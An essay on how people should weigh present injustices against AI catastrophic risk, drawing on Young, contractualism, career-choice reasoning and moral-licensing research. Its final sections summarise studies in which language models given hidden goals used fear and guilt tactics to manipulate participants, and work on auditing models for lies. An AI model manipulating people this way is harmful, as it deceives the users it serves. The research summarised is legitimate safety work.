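The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought that duties of justice come from taking part in the same social processes. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), she rejected both the view that we owe justice only to fellow citizens and Singer's view that we owe the same to everyone.

Her main example was the clothing trade. The American retailer J.C. Penney had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries, and an order could pass through an importer, an exporter and a contractor before it reached the factory. Workers as young as 13 often sewed for 10 to 16 hours a day in busy seasons. A manager who has workers beaten is plainly guilty of that, but he can say that he pays low wages because his rivals would otherwise undercut him. The exporter who pushes him for lower prices is under pressure too, and shoppers are just trying to buy clothes.

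Young called the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model, in which people find whoever caused a harm and blame or punish them. She still applied it to the violent manager, but thought it left too much out. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, even if nobody can trace a particular harm to a particular shopper. The others remain responsible even if the manager is convicted. Young also used the model to question conditions that people treat as normal, such as wages below subsistence. The main aim is to prevent further harm rather than punish past harm, and people can meet their responsibility only by acting together.

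Young admitted that it would be too much to ask anyone to work on every injustice they are connected to. In her unfinished book she proposed four things to consider, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responsibility for Justice* sets out:

- power, or how much influence a person has over the process;
- privilege, or how easily they could change their habits or take action;
- interest, or how much they have at stake, which gives victims some responsibility too;
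- collective ability, or how well they can mobilise with others.

People have some discretion about how much to do, but others may criticise them for doing too little or for doing something useless.

The philosopher Maeve McKeown later objected that Young was too gentle with the powerful. As *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) explains, McKeown calls a structural injustice avoidable if powerful agents could change it and don't, and deliberate if they keep it going for their own gain. In both cases, those agents bear moral responsibility. *The Benchmark Trap* argues that the unfairness in standard tests of AI systems is avoidable in this sense, since most people who build the tests mean well. Low pay for data workers would also be avoidable if the company could easily pay them a decent wage.

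One weakness of the model is that it makes responsibility depend on connection, so it can't replace beneficence. If an earthquake destroys a remote village, its people may need help more than anyone, even though hardly anyone outside has contributed to their trouble.

### Two employees

Imagine an engineer who maintains software that her employer sells to an immigration enforcement agency. Enforcing immigration law is not unjust in itself, so she first has to find out whether the agency is wronging people. Suppose the software often confuses people with similar names, and the agency detains them for weeks before anyone checks their identity.

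Young distinguished structural injustice from deliberate repression by a state. An officer who knowingly detains the wrong person is guilty, and an executive who sells him the means to do it may be guilty too. The engineer instead shares responsibility for the more ordinary arrangements that let the errors continue, such as a contract that rewards the number of matches and a sales team that never hears about the mistakes.

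The engineer probably can't cancel the contract, but she has some power because few other people know how often the matches are wrong. She has enough privilege to take some risk if she has savings and could find another job, but much less if her visa depends on her job. The detainees and their families have the greatest interest in change, and Young would say that they share responsibility for bringing it about. Many of them can't safely speak up, though, so the engineer should at least find out what they want. Her collective ability depends on whether colleagues agree with her and whether there are immigrant rights groups to work with.

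The result is a fairly strong duty to tell others about the errors and join them in pressing for a change. Resigning may not be enough. Young thought that a lone shopper's boycott wouldn't improve conditions in a factory, and a lone resignation may do just as little if the company quickly hires a replacement.

A safety researcher at a company racing to build powerful AI might hear the chief executive say that if the company slows down, a less careful rival will get there first. That is much like the factory owner's excuse. Young took such pressure seriously and pointed out that a state can relieve it by setting standards for every competitor. Her model can also cover a disaster that hasn't happened, because she defined shared responsibility to include "the risks of harmful outcomes".

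The AI race is less obviously a structural injustice, since extinction would kill the executives too. But it is unfair because a small number of people expect to become very rich from it, while billions share the danger without having agreed to it.

The researcher may have more power over that danger than almost anyone outside the company, for example if he decides which evaluations a model must pass before release. He is privileged if his shares have made him rich, though they also give him a reason not to want the race to slow. He has an obvious interest in surviving. His collective ability is high if he belongs to a small group of specialists whom the company would struggle to replace. On all four tests, he has a strong duty to work with others for rules that bind the whole industry. Doing safety research doesn't by itself fulfil that duty, especially if his results mainly help the company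 release models faster.

Each may also have duties related to the other problem. If low-paid workers label the researcher's data, he shares responsibility for their conditions. If the engineer's employer also trains advanced models, she shares some responsibility for the race. Neither can dismiss the other problem as belonging to a different field. But the four tests mostly measure what a person can change and how easily, not how bad each harm is, so they don't settle which duty comes first when time is short.

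### Strong claims and small risks

Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, judges conduct by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In its usual form, each person can object only on their own behalf, so a million people with headaches can't combine their complaints to outweigh one person's death. Heikkinen argues that longtermism conflicts with such views, and so does Curran in *Longtermism and aggregation*.

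The conflict also arises among people alive today. The table compares three uses of $1 million. The first row uses the earlier assumption that $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The second uses an assumed cost of $2 per child for supplements, and the third uses the assumption that $1 million could rescue one prisoner whom guards would otherwise certainly kill.

| Use of $1 million | People who benefit | Fall in each person's chance of dying | Expected lives saved |
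|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 8.2 billion | 1 in 1 million | 8,200 |
| Vitamin A supplements | 500,000 | 1 in 1,750 | 286 |
| Rescuing the prisoner | 1 | Certain death to none | 1 |

Ranking by expected lives saved puts AI safety first and the prisoner last. An ex ante contractualist, who looks at each person's prospects before anyone acts, reverses the order. On this view, the prisoner has by far the strongest claim, and each child's claim is about 570 times as strong as that of any one person the AI work would protect.

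An ex post contractualist looks at what eventually happens to people. About 286 children will almost certainly live because of the supplements, and although nobody can name them, each has as much at stake as the prisoner. This strengthens the case for the supplements but not for the AI work, which will almost certainly save nobody. If contractualists discount a claim by the chance that acting on it will make any difference, the claims for AI safety stay weak. Looking at the far future, Curran (2022) concluded that on both approaches efforts to reduce catastrophic risk typically create "extremely weak claims" from future people. Each person's claim is weak because we are so unsure of making a difference to them, not because future lives are less valuable.

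The philosopher Tomi Francis objects that the ex ante view gives implausible priority to people we can identify over people we can't, and that the ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons. Francis accepts that no number of trivial harms can outweigh a serious one. But the harm in the table is death, which is serious for everyone, and Francis thinks we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than the certainty of the same harm to a few. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under.

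The ex ante ranking also depends on how the work is divided among actors. One donor who gave $1 billion to AI safety would lower everyone's chance of dying by 1 in 1,000. That is more than the child's 1 in 1,750, so each person would have a stronger claim than the child. Yet this donor hardly seems to have a better reason to give than a thousand donors who each give $1 million to the same effort. A treaty that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would do far more for each person than the supplements do. So even on the ex ante view, governments could have compelling reasons to prevent a catastrophe when a small donor's reasons looked weak.

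Creating a risk is also different from failing to reduce one. People can reasonably object to a company that exposes them to a 10% chance of death without asking, whether or not a donor owes them protection from it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that developers might owe compensation to everyone they expose to risk. Nobody could collect compensation after extinction, so in that case developers' duty has to be to make the risk acceptably small in advance. The best reason to regard catastrophic risk as a matter of justice is that the people who would die also have strong claims, and those claims are against particular companies.

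### Whose dangers set the agenda

In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker argues that waiting for a threat to the most privileged implies that earlier threats didn't matter, even if nobody says so "out loud". Her argument is about equal standing, and her list of people already at risk includes those in countries close to climate catastrophe.

Whether Whittaker is right about a particular person depends on how they would respond to an equally large danger that spared the rich. Someone who worries about AI because it could kill billions would presumably be just as worried. But someone who takes a danger seriously only when it could kill every human would dismiss any danger that spared the rich. Musk's reported answer to Gebru about climate change is close to this second position. So Whittaker's argument is a fair criticism of some reasons for focusing on extinction, but not of concern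 about extinction in general.

Critics in the Global South, the poorer countries mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, make a related complaint about who gets to choose the agenda. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 26.8% of the African states it had data on showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. No African country had an AI safety institute, while the United States, Britain, Japan and several others did. Ugandan police said that face recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, which worried activists because of the government's human rights record. Segun and colleagues want an African safety institute and tests that cover more than 25 African languages, rather than an end to work on AI safety.

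Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that what counts as a "worst case" depends on culture. The realistic bad outcome they describe is that rich countries and companies write the rules and everyone else has to live with them. Culture may well influence which disaster people fear most or how they would trade one against another, but it doesn't affect whether an AI takeover would kill someone in Lagos. So their argument is a good reason to include more people in the decision, but not to doubt the danger.

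Defenders of work on catastrophic risk reply that disasters usually hit the poorest hardest. COVID-19 and the crisis in Ukraine pushed another 93 million people into extreme poverty, according to United Nations figures that Yuan cites. Segun and colleagues agree that AI's risks may be more severe where people are already vulnerable. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that the development of dangerous AI might depend on a country in the Global South, for instance because a model has to learn that country's physical environment. Such a country could then help prevent a catastrophe.

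The reply is convincing about pandemics, wars and economic crashes, but weaker about extinction, which would kill rich and poor alike. It doesn't address the complaint about who decides. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* recommends "convincing global south policy makers" that highly capable AI is a serious danger, which is different from asking them what they think the dangers are. For example, a limit on open-weight models might protect Kenyans from a catastrophe while making it harder for Kenyan companies to build anything of their own.

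### Whether anyone owes justice to future people

Suppose a company buries toxic waste in containers that will leak in 150 years. The children the waste will poison don't exist yet, but the company still seems to wrong them. They will have rights when they are alive, and its decision today will violate those rights. Anyone who helps set up a dictatorship that lasts for centuries wrongs future people in the same way.

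As with climate policy, a different choice would have led to different children being born, so a poisoned child can't say that the company made her worse off. One possible answer is that her right not to be poisoned doesn't depend on that comparison. Anyone who rejects this answer needs another explanation of why burying the waste is wrong.

Extinction is different because people who never exist have no rights for anyone to violate. Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism, because contractualism is based on what we could justify to individuals rather than on the total amount of good.

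Young's model only partly fits future people, because they can't cooperate with us. But she drew on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argued that we have obligations to everyone whose actions we take for granted when we act. A company that borrows for 30 years to build data centres relies on today's children to run them and on people not yet born to pay for what they produce. By O'Neill's reasoning, the company already has obligations to both groups. Hardly anyone's plans rely on people 10,000 years from now, so this reasoning supports duties of justice to the next few generations much better than duties to the far future.

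## How one person can divide time, money and effort

Two people can agree about which problem is worst and still have good reasons to do different things. A machine learning engineer and a prison nurse might both think an AI catastrophe is the greater danger. The engineer could probably help prevent one. The nurse would have to retrain for years to do that, but she already sees which prisoners come back from questioning with bruises and could help document the abuse.

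### Fit, other people and four resources

80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* defines personal fit as how well someone can expect to perform in a job, compared with the typical person in that field, if they work at it. Fit therefore multiplies the good that an average worker does. Suppose the average AI safety researcher does 10 units of good a year and the average prison reformer does 6. Someone with a fit of 0.5 for research and 2 for prison reform would do 5 units as a researcher and 12 as a reformer, so they should choose prison reform even though the average researcher does more good.

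Personal fit can make a big difference. 80,000 Hours cites a study of leaders in many fields in which the top tenth made about half of all contributions and the bottom half made about 15%. On those figures, the average person in the top tenth contributed roughly 17 times as much as the average person in the bottom half, though some of that was luck. If an hour of work on one cause does a hundred times as much good as an hour on another, even a 17-fold difference in fit won't change which cause is the better choice.

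People are also bad at predicting their own fit. Even the best hiring methods that 80,000 Hours lists have a correlation of only about 0.4 with later performance, so they explain less than a fifth of the variation in it. 80,000 Hours recommends short tests before committing to years of study, such as talking to people in the field and then doing a project for a few weeks. *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* describes people who felt motivated to work on climate change or gender equality and concluded that their fit must make it the best thing they could do. An AI researcher who enjoys difficult mathematics can make the same mistake.

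A person's best choice also depends on what other people are doing. Suppose a safety group and a civil rights group each need one person. Ana would do 10 units of good at the safety group and 8 at the civil rights group, while Ben would do 9 and 2. Ana is better than Ben at both jobs and would do the most good at the safety group, but the two of them do 12 units in total if she takes that job and 17 if she leaves it to Ben. As EA Forum's *Personal fit* notes, when people can coordinate, someone may do more good overall by taking a job that suits them less well.

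A person can also give different resources to different causes. Working hours are hard to move between causes because the work depends on particular skills, while money is easy to move. Voting takes half an hour, and although a vote can't be donated to a charity, one ballot covers many issues. Speaking to friends, colleagues and legislators takes little effort, but it stops being useful if they stop listening. The engineer can vote against a sheriff who tolerates beatings without taking any noticeable time from her research.

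### Forty hours and two causes

Suppose someone has 40 hours a week to divide between AI safety, which gets x hours, and prison reform, which gets y. The good she does is

value = 2√x + √y

The square roots mean each extra hour on a cause adds less good than the one before, perhaps because she does the most useful tasks first and then gets tired. The 2 means she does twice as much good in AI safety for the same hours.

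Her split is best when one more hour would add the same amount to either cause. An extra hour adds about 1/√x in AI safety and 1/(2√y) in prison reform. These are equal when x is four times y, so she should spend 32 hours on AI safety and 8 on prison reform. This split is worth 2√32 + √8 ≈ 14.1, while spending all 40 hours on AI safety is worth 2√40 ≈ 12.6.

The table shows what happens to the same two plans if the returns behave differently. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

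| Returns to her hours | Value | 32 and 8 hours | All 40 on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | 2√x + √y | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Constant | 2x + y | 72 | 80 |
| Growing with expertise | (2x² + y²) ÷ 40 | 52.8 | 80 |

If returns are constant, every hour she spends on AI safety does twice as much good as an hour spent elsewhere, so she has no reason to split her time. If returns grow, splitting her time is even worse, because it takes hours away from the field where practice is making her more useful.

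Most careers probably combine these patterns. A researcher gets better over the years, which is a reason to stay in one field, but her fiftieth hour of work in a week may accomplish almost nothing. She could reasonably specialise for a decade and still volunteer at a legal clinic on Saturdays.

Splitting also takes extra time, such as for reading and meetings in a second field. With diminishing returns, the most she can achieve with T useful hours is √(5T), which falls to 12.6 when T is 32. So if keeping up with two fields takes more than 8 of her 40 hours, she would do better to choose one.

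### One person and a large cause

In the example, the returns diminish because of her own limits. A big cause also has diminishing returns, and people sometimes argue that they should spread their effort for that reason, but one person adds too little work to make a noticeable difference to those returns. Suppose 10,000 people each work 40 hours a week on a cause, and what they achieve grows with the square root of their total hours. If one more person joins full-time, the value of an extra hour falls by about 0.005%. If the cause was the best use of her first hour, it will still be the best use of her fortieth unless she is tired.

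*The one charity theorem* makes this point about donations. When a gift is small compared with the charities' budgets, its effect is very nearly

good done ≈ (dollars to A × good per dollar at A) + (dollars to B × good per dollar at B)

A donor choosing between two charities does the most good by giving every dollar to the one that does more good per dollar. This holds even if she is unsure which one that is, because she can use her best guess for each. It doesn't hold if the gift is large or the charity is tiny. If a neighbourhood legal clinic needs $300 to keep its phone line, a donor with $1,000 might pay the $300 and send the rest elsewhere.

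The economist Steven Landsburg made a similar argument for giving to only one charity. Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, objected that Landsburg had assumed that the total a person gives is fixed. Someone who gives $50 because a friend is running a marathon might not otherwise have given that $50 to any charity. This is a fair point about how people behave, but it doesn't help a donor who has already decided to give $1,000 and wants to know where to give it.

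A donor might also split a gift because she dislikes risk. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, considers $200 and two charities, where each $100 does either 1 or 2 units of good. Suppose each charity is equally likely to do either, independently of the other. If the donor gives everything to one charity, she has an even chance of doing 2 or 4 units. If she splits the money, she has a 25% chance of doing 2, a 50% chance of doing 3 and a 25% chance of doing 4. The average is 3 either way, so a donor who cares only about expected value will be indifferent.

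Buchak thinks it can be rational to give more weight to worse outcomes. One way is to count the guaranteed 2 units in full and square the probability of getting each further unit. Giving to one charity then scores 2 + 2 × 0.5² = 2.5, and splitting scores 2 + 0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 2.63.

In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) replies that we should reject this kind of caution when other people's welfare is at stake, and that the best reasons for splitting mostly apply to large grantmakers. If one charity is slightly better on average, a donor who splits her gift lowers the risk that her own giving achieves little, but she can expect to help people less. Buchak also accepts that caution doesn't always favour splitting. If everyone else is giving to charity A, a cautious donor should give everything to B, because that hedges their combined bet.

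### Working on one cause and giving to another

Many people compromise by working on one cause and donating to another. An engineer might spend her career on AI safety and give a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity. The best argument for this is that her skills affect how much her work achieves, but not how much her donations achieve. She may be three times as useful in a laboratory as the average researcher, but her $10,000 buys as many mosquito nets as anyone else's. If safety groups have plenty of money but can't find enough skilled people, it could easily make sense for her to work on safety and donate elsewhere.

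If the groups are short of money too, the compromise is harder to defend. On the earlier assumption that $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, her $10,000 would save about 82 people in expectation through AI safety and about 3 through vitamin A supplements. If she believes those figures, the compromise seems to give up many expected lives for a feeling of balance. If she believes the most pessimistic estimates instead, she clearly should give to the supplements. She might then wonder whether she is in the right career, though a very good fit could still justify it.

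The donation also doesn't settle any duty of justice she has through her job, for example to underpaid workers who label her employer's data.

### Choosing without knowing which moral view is right

A person may also split her effort because she doesn't know which moral view is correct, and more research on AI or malaria won't settle that question. For example, she might find it plausible both that future people count as much as living ones and that victims of injustice have claims that no number of future lives can outweigh.

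Coefficient Giving, a large funder of both AI safety and global health, divides its money among several sets of moral and practical assumptions, an approach it calls worldview diversification. The idea comes from co-founder Karnofsky's essay *Worldview Diversification* (2016). The organisation's current version, also titled *Worldview Diversification*, has four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Coefficient Giving argues that no neutral scale exists for comparing them, that each has a limited number of excellent projects to fund, and that an organisation with staff in several fields can change direction quickly when its views change.

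The main objection, which Coefficient Giving also sets out, is that by spreading its money across worldviews it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". An investor who knew which share would do best would buy only that one, and a donor who knew which worldview was right would fund only the causes it favors. Coefficient Giving accepts this drawback because it doesn't think it can identify the right standard.

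Most of these reasons are weaker for an individual. A $2,000 gift won't meet the funding needs of the best projects in any worldview, and Coefficient Giving says it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on one area. The lack of a common scale is as much of a problem for a small donor as for a large one. But if two options really can't be compared, it seems just as reasonable to put everything into either one as to split money or effort between them.

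Bostrom (2009) suggested another method, the moral parliament, in which you imagine that each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true. The delegates then bargain and vote on what you should do. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour picking the winner by a random draw in which each option's chance equals its share of the vote. Even a theory with few delegates then has some power, and all the delegates have a reason to make a deal instead of risking the draw.

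Suppose the engineer is 60% confident in a view that puts preventing extinction first and 40% confident in one that puts justice first. Under simple majority rule, the extinction party would decide everything. If the parties bargain, the extinction party might get her career, which it cares about most, while the justice party might get her donations, her vote and a promise that she will never work on surveillance software. Each party would give up what it wanted least, and the result would look much like the usual compromise.

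However, the outcome depends on rules that the model doesn't supply. Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor" and said it was a bit under-determined. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) makes one version precise by treating the theories as parties to a negotiation. But the deal in any negotiation depends partly on what happens if the talks fail, and someone has to decide what that would be. The engineer sets the rules for her own parliament, so she can easily choose ones that lead to what she already wanted to do. The exercise is still useful if she writes down the rules before working out the result.

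### How much anyone has to do

All these methods assume she has already decided how much effort to give. Singer's principle, that we ought to prevent bad things when we can do so without a comparable sacrifice, has no obvious stopping point. Someone who takes home $60,000 a year could live on $16,000 and save about eight lives by spending the rest on mosquito nets. She could then ask whether her few remaining comforts matter as much as saving a ninth life.

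The demandingness objection is that a moral principle can't be right if it requires this much of people. The philosopher David Sobel replied that people who make this objection are already giving more weight to the donor's burden in helping than to the child's harm in going without help, which is the very thing in dispute. Liam Murphy proposed that nobody has to give more than they would if everyone did their fair share, which would make most people's duties fairly light. But this limit would also allow a bystander to save only one of two drowning children if the other bystander walked away, which seems wrong.

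Immanuel Kant thought that helping others is an imperfect duty, meaning that we must make other people's happiness one of our aims but have some latitude about whom to help, when and how much. A perfect duty, such as keeping a promise, leaves no such latitude. On this view, a person can choose prison reform over AI safety without first proving that it does more good. In *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, Lim reaches a similar conclusion from effective altruists' own commitments. They say they are open to different moral views, causes and kinds of evidence, so Lim thinks they can't consistently criticise many of the people who give to charities they don't recommend.

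In 1973 Bernard Williams argued that judging actions only by their outcomes can undermine a person's integrity. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family, who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and if he refuses, it will hire someone who will do the work with more enthusiasm. If only outcomes count, George should probably take the job. Williams objected that people's deepest commitments are part of who they are. If they have to drop those commitments whenever doing so would produce better outcomes, their actions no longer come from their own convictions.

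This is a good reason not to tell a lifelong prison reformer that she must retrain because an estimate has changed. But Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In another of his examples, a traveller can save 19 captives by shooting another, and Williams thought he probably should. A commitment also isn't good just because it is deep, since a bigot may have built his life around his convictions too.

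None of these arguments clearly permits a person to ignore an injustice altogether, though a lot depends on what "ignore" means. If it means not working on the problem, everyone has to ignore most injustices, because there are too many for one person to work on. If it means refusing to sign a petition or tell the truth about what she saw, when doing so would require almost no sacrifice, neither the demandingness objection nor integrity gives her much of an excuse. Latitude might excuse her on some occasions but not on all of them. But a person who signed every worthy petition would have little time for anything else, so she still has to choose among even these small acts.

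The engineer's latitude in choosing which wrongs to fight also doesn't cover wrongs she is helping to commit. She may leave the fight against torture in a distant country to others, but if her own code helps the torturers find people, she has a duty of justice to stop helping them, and on Young's model she shares responsibility even if her part is small.

### Whether one good deed excuses the next

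People who divide their effort may worry about moral licensing, the tendency to feel that one good deed excuses them from the next. In the original experiments, published by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller in 2001, people who had just had a chance to show they weren't prejudiced were more willing to say that a job suited a man or a white person better.

Early reviews suggested that the effect was fairly dependable. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who had first done something good then behaved worse than about 62% of the comparison group. But published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones. When other researchers corrected the early reviews for this bias, one method reduced the effect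 to 0.18 and another to slightly below zero.

Attempts to replicate moral licensing experiments have mostly failed. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014) reported failed attempts, the largest with 940 participants, to reproduce a well-known finding that people give less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. All but one of the same researchers published *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* a year later. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated one of Monin and Miller's experiments with 932 Americans. They found almost no effect when the question was about race, and an effect in the opposite direction when it was about gender.

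Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, reran a random sample of published experiments online with two and a half times as many participants. Licensing had appeared in 73% of the original findings but in only 8% of the 25 new ones. Another 20% showed consistency, in which people who have done one good thing go on to behave better, and 72% showed no clear effect. Three of the five consistency results were about charitable giving.

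However, rerunning the experiments online may have hidden a real effect. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined 115 experiments and, after correcting for publication bias, estimated an effect of 0.51 among people who knew someone was watching and about zero among people who were alone. They suggest that once people have earned a good reputation, they can relax a little without losing it. Their explanation is plausible, but the estimate for people who were watched comes from only 11 results with 546 participants, and the true effect could be anywhere from zero to 0.79.

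*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 217 results and separated studies of later bad behaviour, such as cheating, from studies of later good behaviour, such as giving. This distinction is useful for someone choosing between causes. After a good deed, people behaved somewhat worse when researchers gave them a chance to do something bad. When the later act was a good one, the average effect was close to zero, but it was clearly positive in studies that followed a small request with a larger one. In one of these, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. Both requests often concern the same cause, so these studies are weaker evidence that donating to AI safety would lead someone to donate to help prisoners.

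Most of these experiments also measured what people did within minutes, not how they divided their effort over a decade. Still, they give the engineer little reason to fear that her work on AI will make her less generous to other causes. If colleagues' praise for that work does tempt her to give less, she can set up an automatic monthly payment to the prison charity, which will continue even when she feels she has done enough.

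## Research that reduces both kinds of harm

People have less need to divide their effort if one project can reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk. Some research does this, but few papers try, and those that do often help one aim more than the other.

### Four ways of dealing with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They asked how directly each paper engages with the other field's positions, and how far it integrates the two fields' concerns or methods. They used the answers to define four modes of engagement.

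| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Keeps to its own field | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Sets both fields' concerns side by side but avoids their disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Works on a shared problem and is open about disagreements | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Attacks the other field's assumptions or priorities | 32 |

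Among the AI ethics and AI safety papers whose full text was available, 95.4% did not engage with the other field. AI ethics papers were more than four times as likely as AI safety papers to be confrontational, while AI safety papers were nearly twice as likely to bridge the two fields.

The language model GPT-6 Luna scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration, with 3 or 4 counting as high. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 of the papers themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. After they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they were convinced, agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures partly reflect how convincing the model's explanations were, so the lower ones are a better guide to its reliability.

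The check also covered only 100 disengaged papers. Even if the model had classified all 100 correctly, it could still have misclassified up to about 3% of the rest. That is roughly 100 papers, more than it counted as bridging, though bridging would still be rare if all of them belonged in that category.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but low scores can't show that anyone refused. Someone writing about how to stop an image classifier failing in fog has no obvious reason to bring up racial bias. So the 95.4% is better evidence of specialisation than of hostility, as is Roytburg and Miller's finding that researchers mostly write with others from their own community.

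### Problems the fields share

AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, results that others can't reproduce, weak governance, undisclosed training data, systems that fail when conditions change, and malicious use. They often have different goals. For example, an ethics researcher may ask whether a rejected loan applicant gets an explanation she can act on, while a safety researcher wants to understand a model well enough to control it. The two fields also share remedies, including auditing, protecting personal data, preventing misuse, and teaching models what people value.

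Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend five bridging problems:

- working out what a test of an AI system can really prove, since many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure;
- finding out when one safeguard undermines another, as when methods that reduce toxic speech bias a model against marginalised groups;
- deciding how open powerful models should be, given that openness helps attackers but secrecy concentrates power;
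- studying how many AI systems behave together, because systems that are safe alone may collude or fail at the same time;
- giving the public enough knowledge and authority to restrain races between companies or states.

Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did the coding behind this list, and nobody compared its work with an independent human reading. The problems are sensible, but their exact ranking deserves little weight.

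The papers that already bridge the two fields mostly discuss values and governance. None of the 59 addresses resistance to attacks and errors, which about a fifth of the disengaged papers cover. Papers that engage with or integrate the other field's concerns mention discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers do, yet they are less likely to offer a method for reducing it. The samples are small, but they suggest that people who want to help both causes could do more building and testing.

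### Measuring how well models persuade and mislead

Today, a persuasive chatbot could talk someone into a bad investment. A much more persuasive one could help a government or a criminal group manipulate millions of people, or help an AI recruit humans during a takeover.

To measure this ability, researchers ask people for an opinion, have them talk to a model with a hidden goal, and ask again. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study that used this method with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while others read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act, for instance by signing a petition or staking part of their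 bonus.

When the researchers told the model to manipulate people, 30.3% of its replies about policy used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8% still used them. But more manipulation often didn't change more minds. The conversations worked best in finance, the only subject in which they clearly changed what people did with their money. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a company can't assume that the results of a test in London apply to users in Delhi.

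What people do with their money may be harder to influence than their opinions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. They preferred a chatbot's advice to a person's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

The same measurements are also used in rules about severe risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2026) presents its manipulation research as part of this work. However, Google calls the threshold exploratory, does not quantify "substantially", and is testing its own product.

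Persuasion in an experiment can also differ greatly from persuasion in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose assistant. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert assistant had few chances to argue its case, and 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned the policy.

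A short persuasion experiment is a reasonable guide to what happens when someone asks a chatbot for investment advice, but it probably exaggerates the danger of covert political persuasion. It is an even weaker guide to AI takeover, because an AI seeking control might need to convince only a few engineers, perhaps over months and with bribes or threats. Researchers can learn little about that from the average effect on thousands of strangers.

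### Auditing and incident reporting

An independent auditor can check whether an AI company's model discriminates, and also whether it deceives people and whether the company's safety claims are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that nobody can currently confirm such claims with confidence.

Companies and auditors mostly argue about how much of a model's inner workings an outsider may see. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested how much this access matters compared with asking the model more questions or having more computing power. The study simulated auditors with small neural networks, varied these three resources, and measured the auditors' errors on three tasks.

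To study discrimination, researchers trained 1,650 simple classifiers with known differences in how they treated two groups. Auditors estimated each difference using 4 to 100 queries, and extra data and computing power helped them more than access to the classifier's internals. Such access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the answer to one query as the answer to another. Access to one internal layer was crucial for detecting lies by four large language models, but seeing more layers didn't always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

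Auditors therefore need different legal powers to find discrimination than to find deception. If a law let them send a model unlimited queries but never look inside it, they could detect discrimination fairly well but deception only poorly. But the classifiers had only five inputs and used artificial data, so auditing a real hiring system may be much harder.

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows how narrow an audit can be. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. The break-in also didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's law on catastrophic risk, because that law covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were being evaluated at the time.

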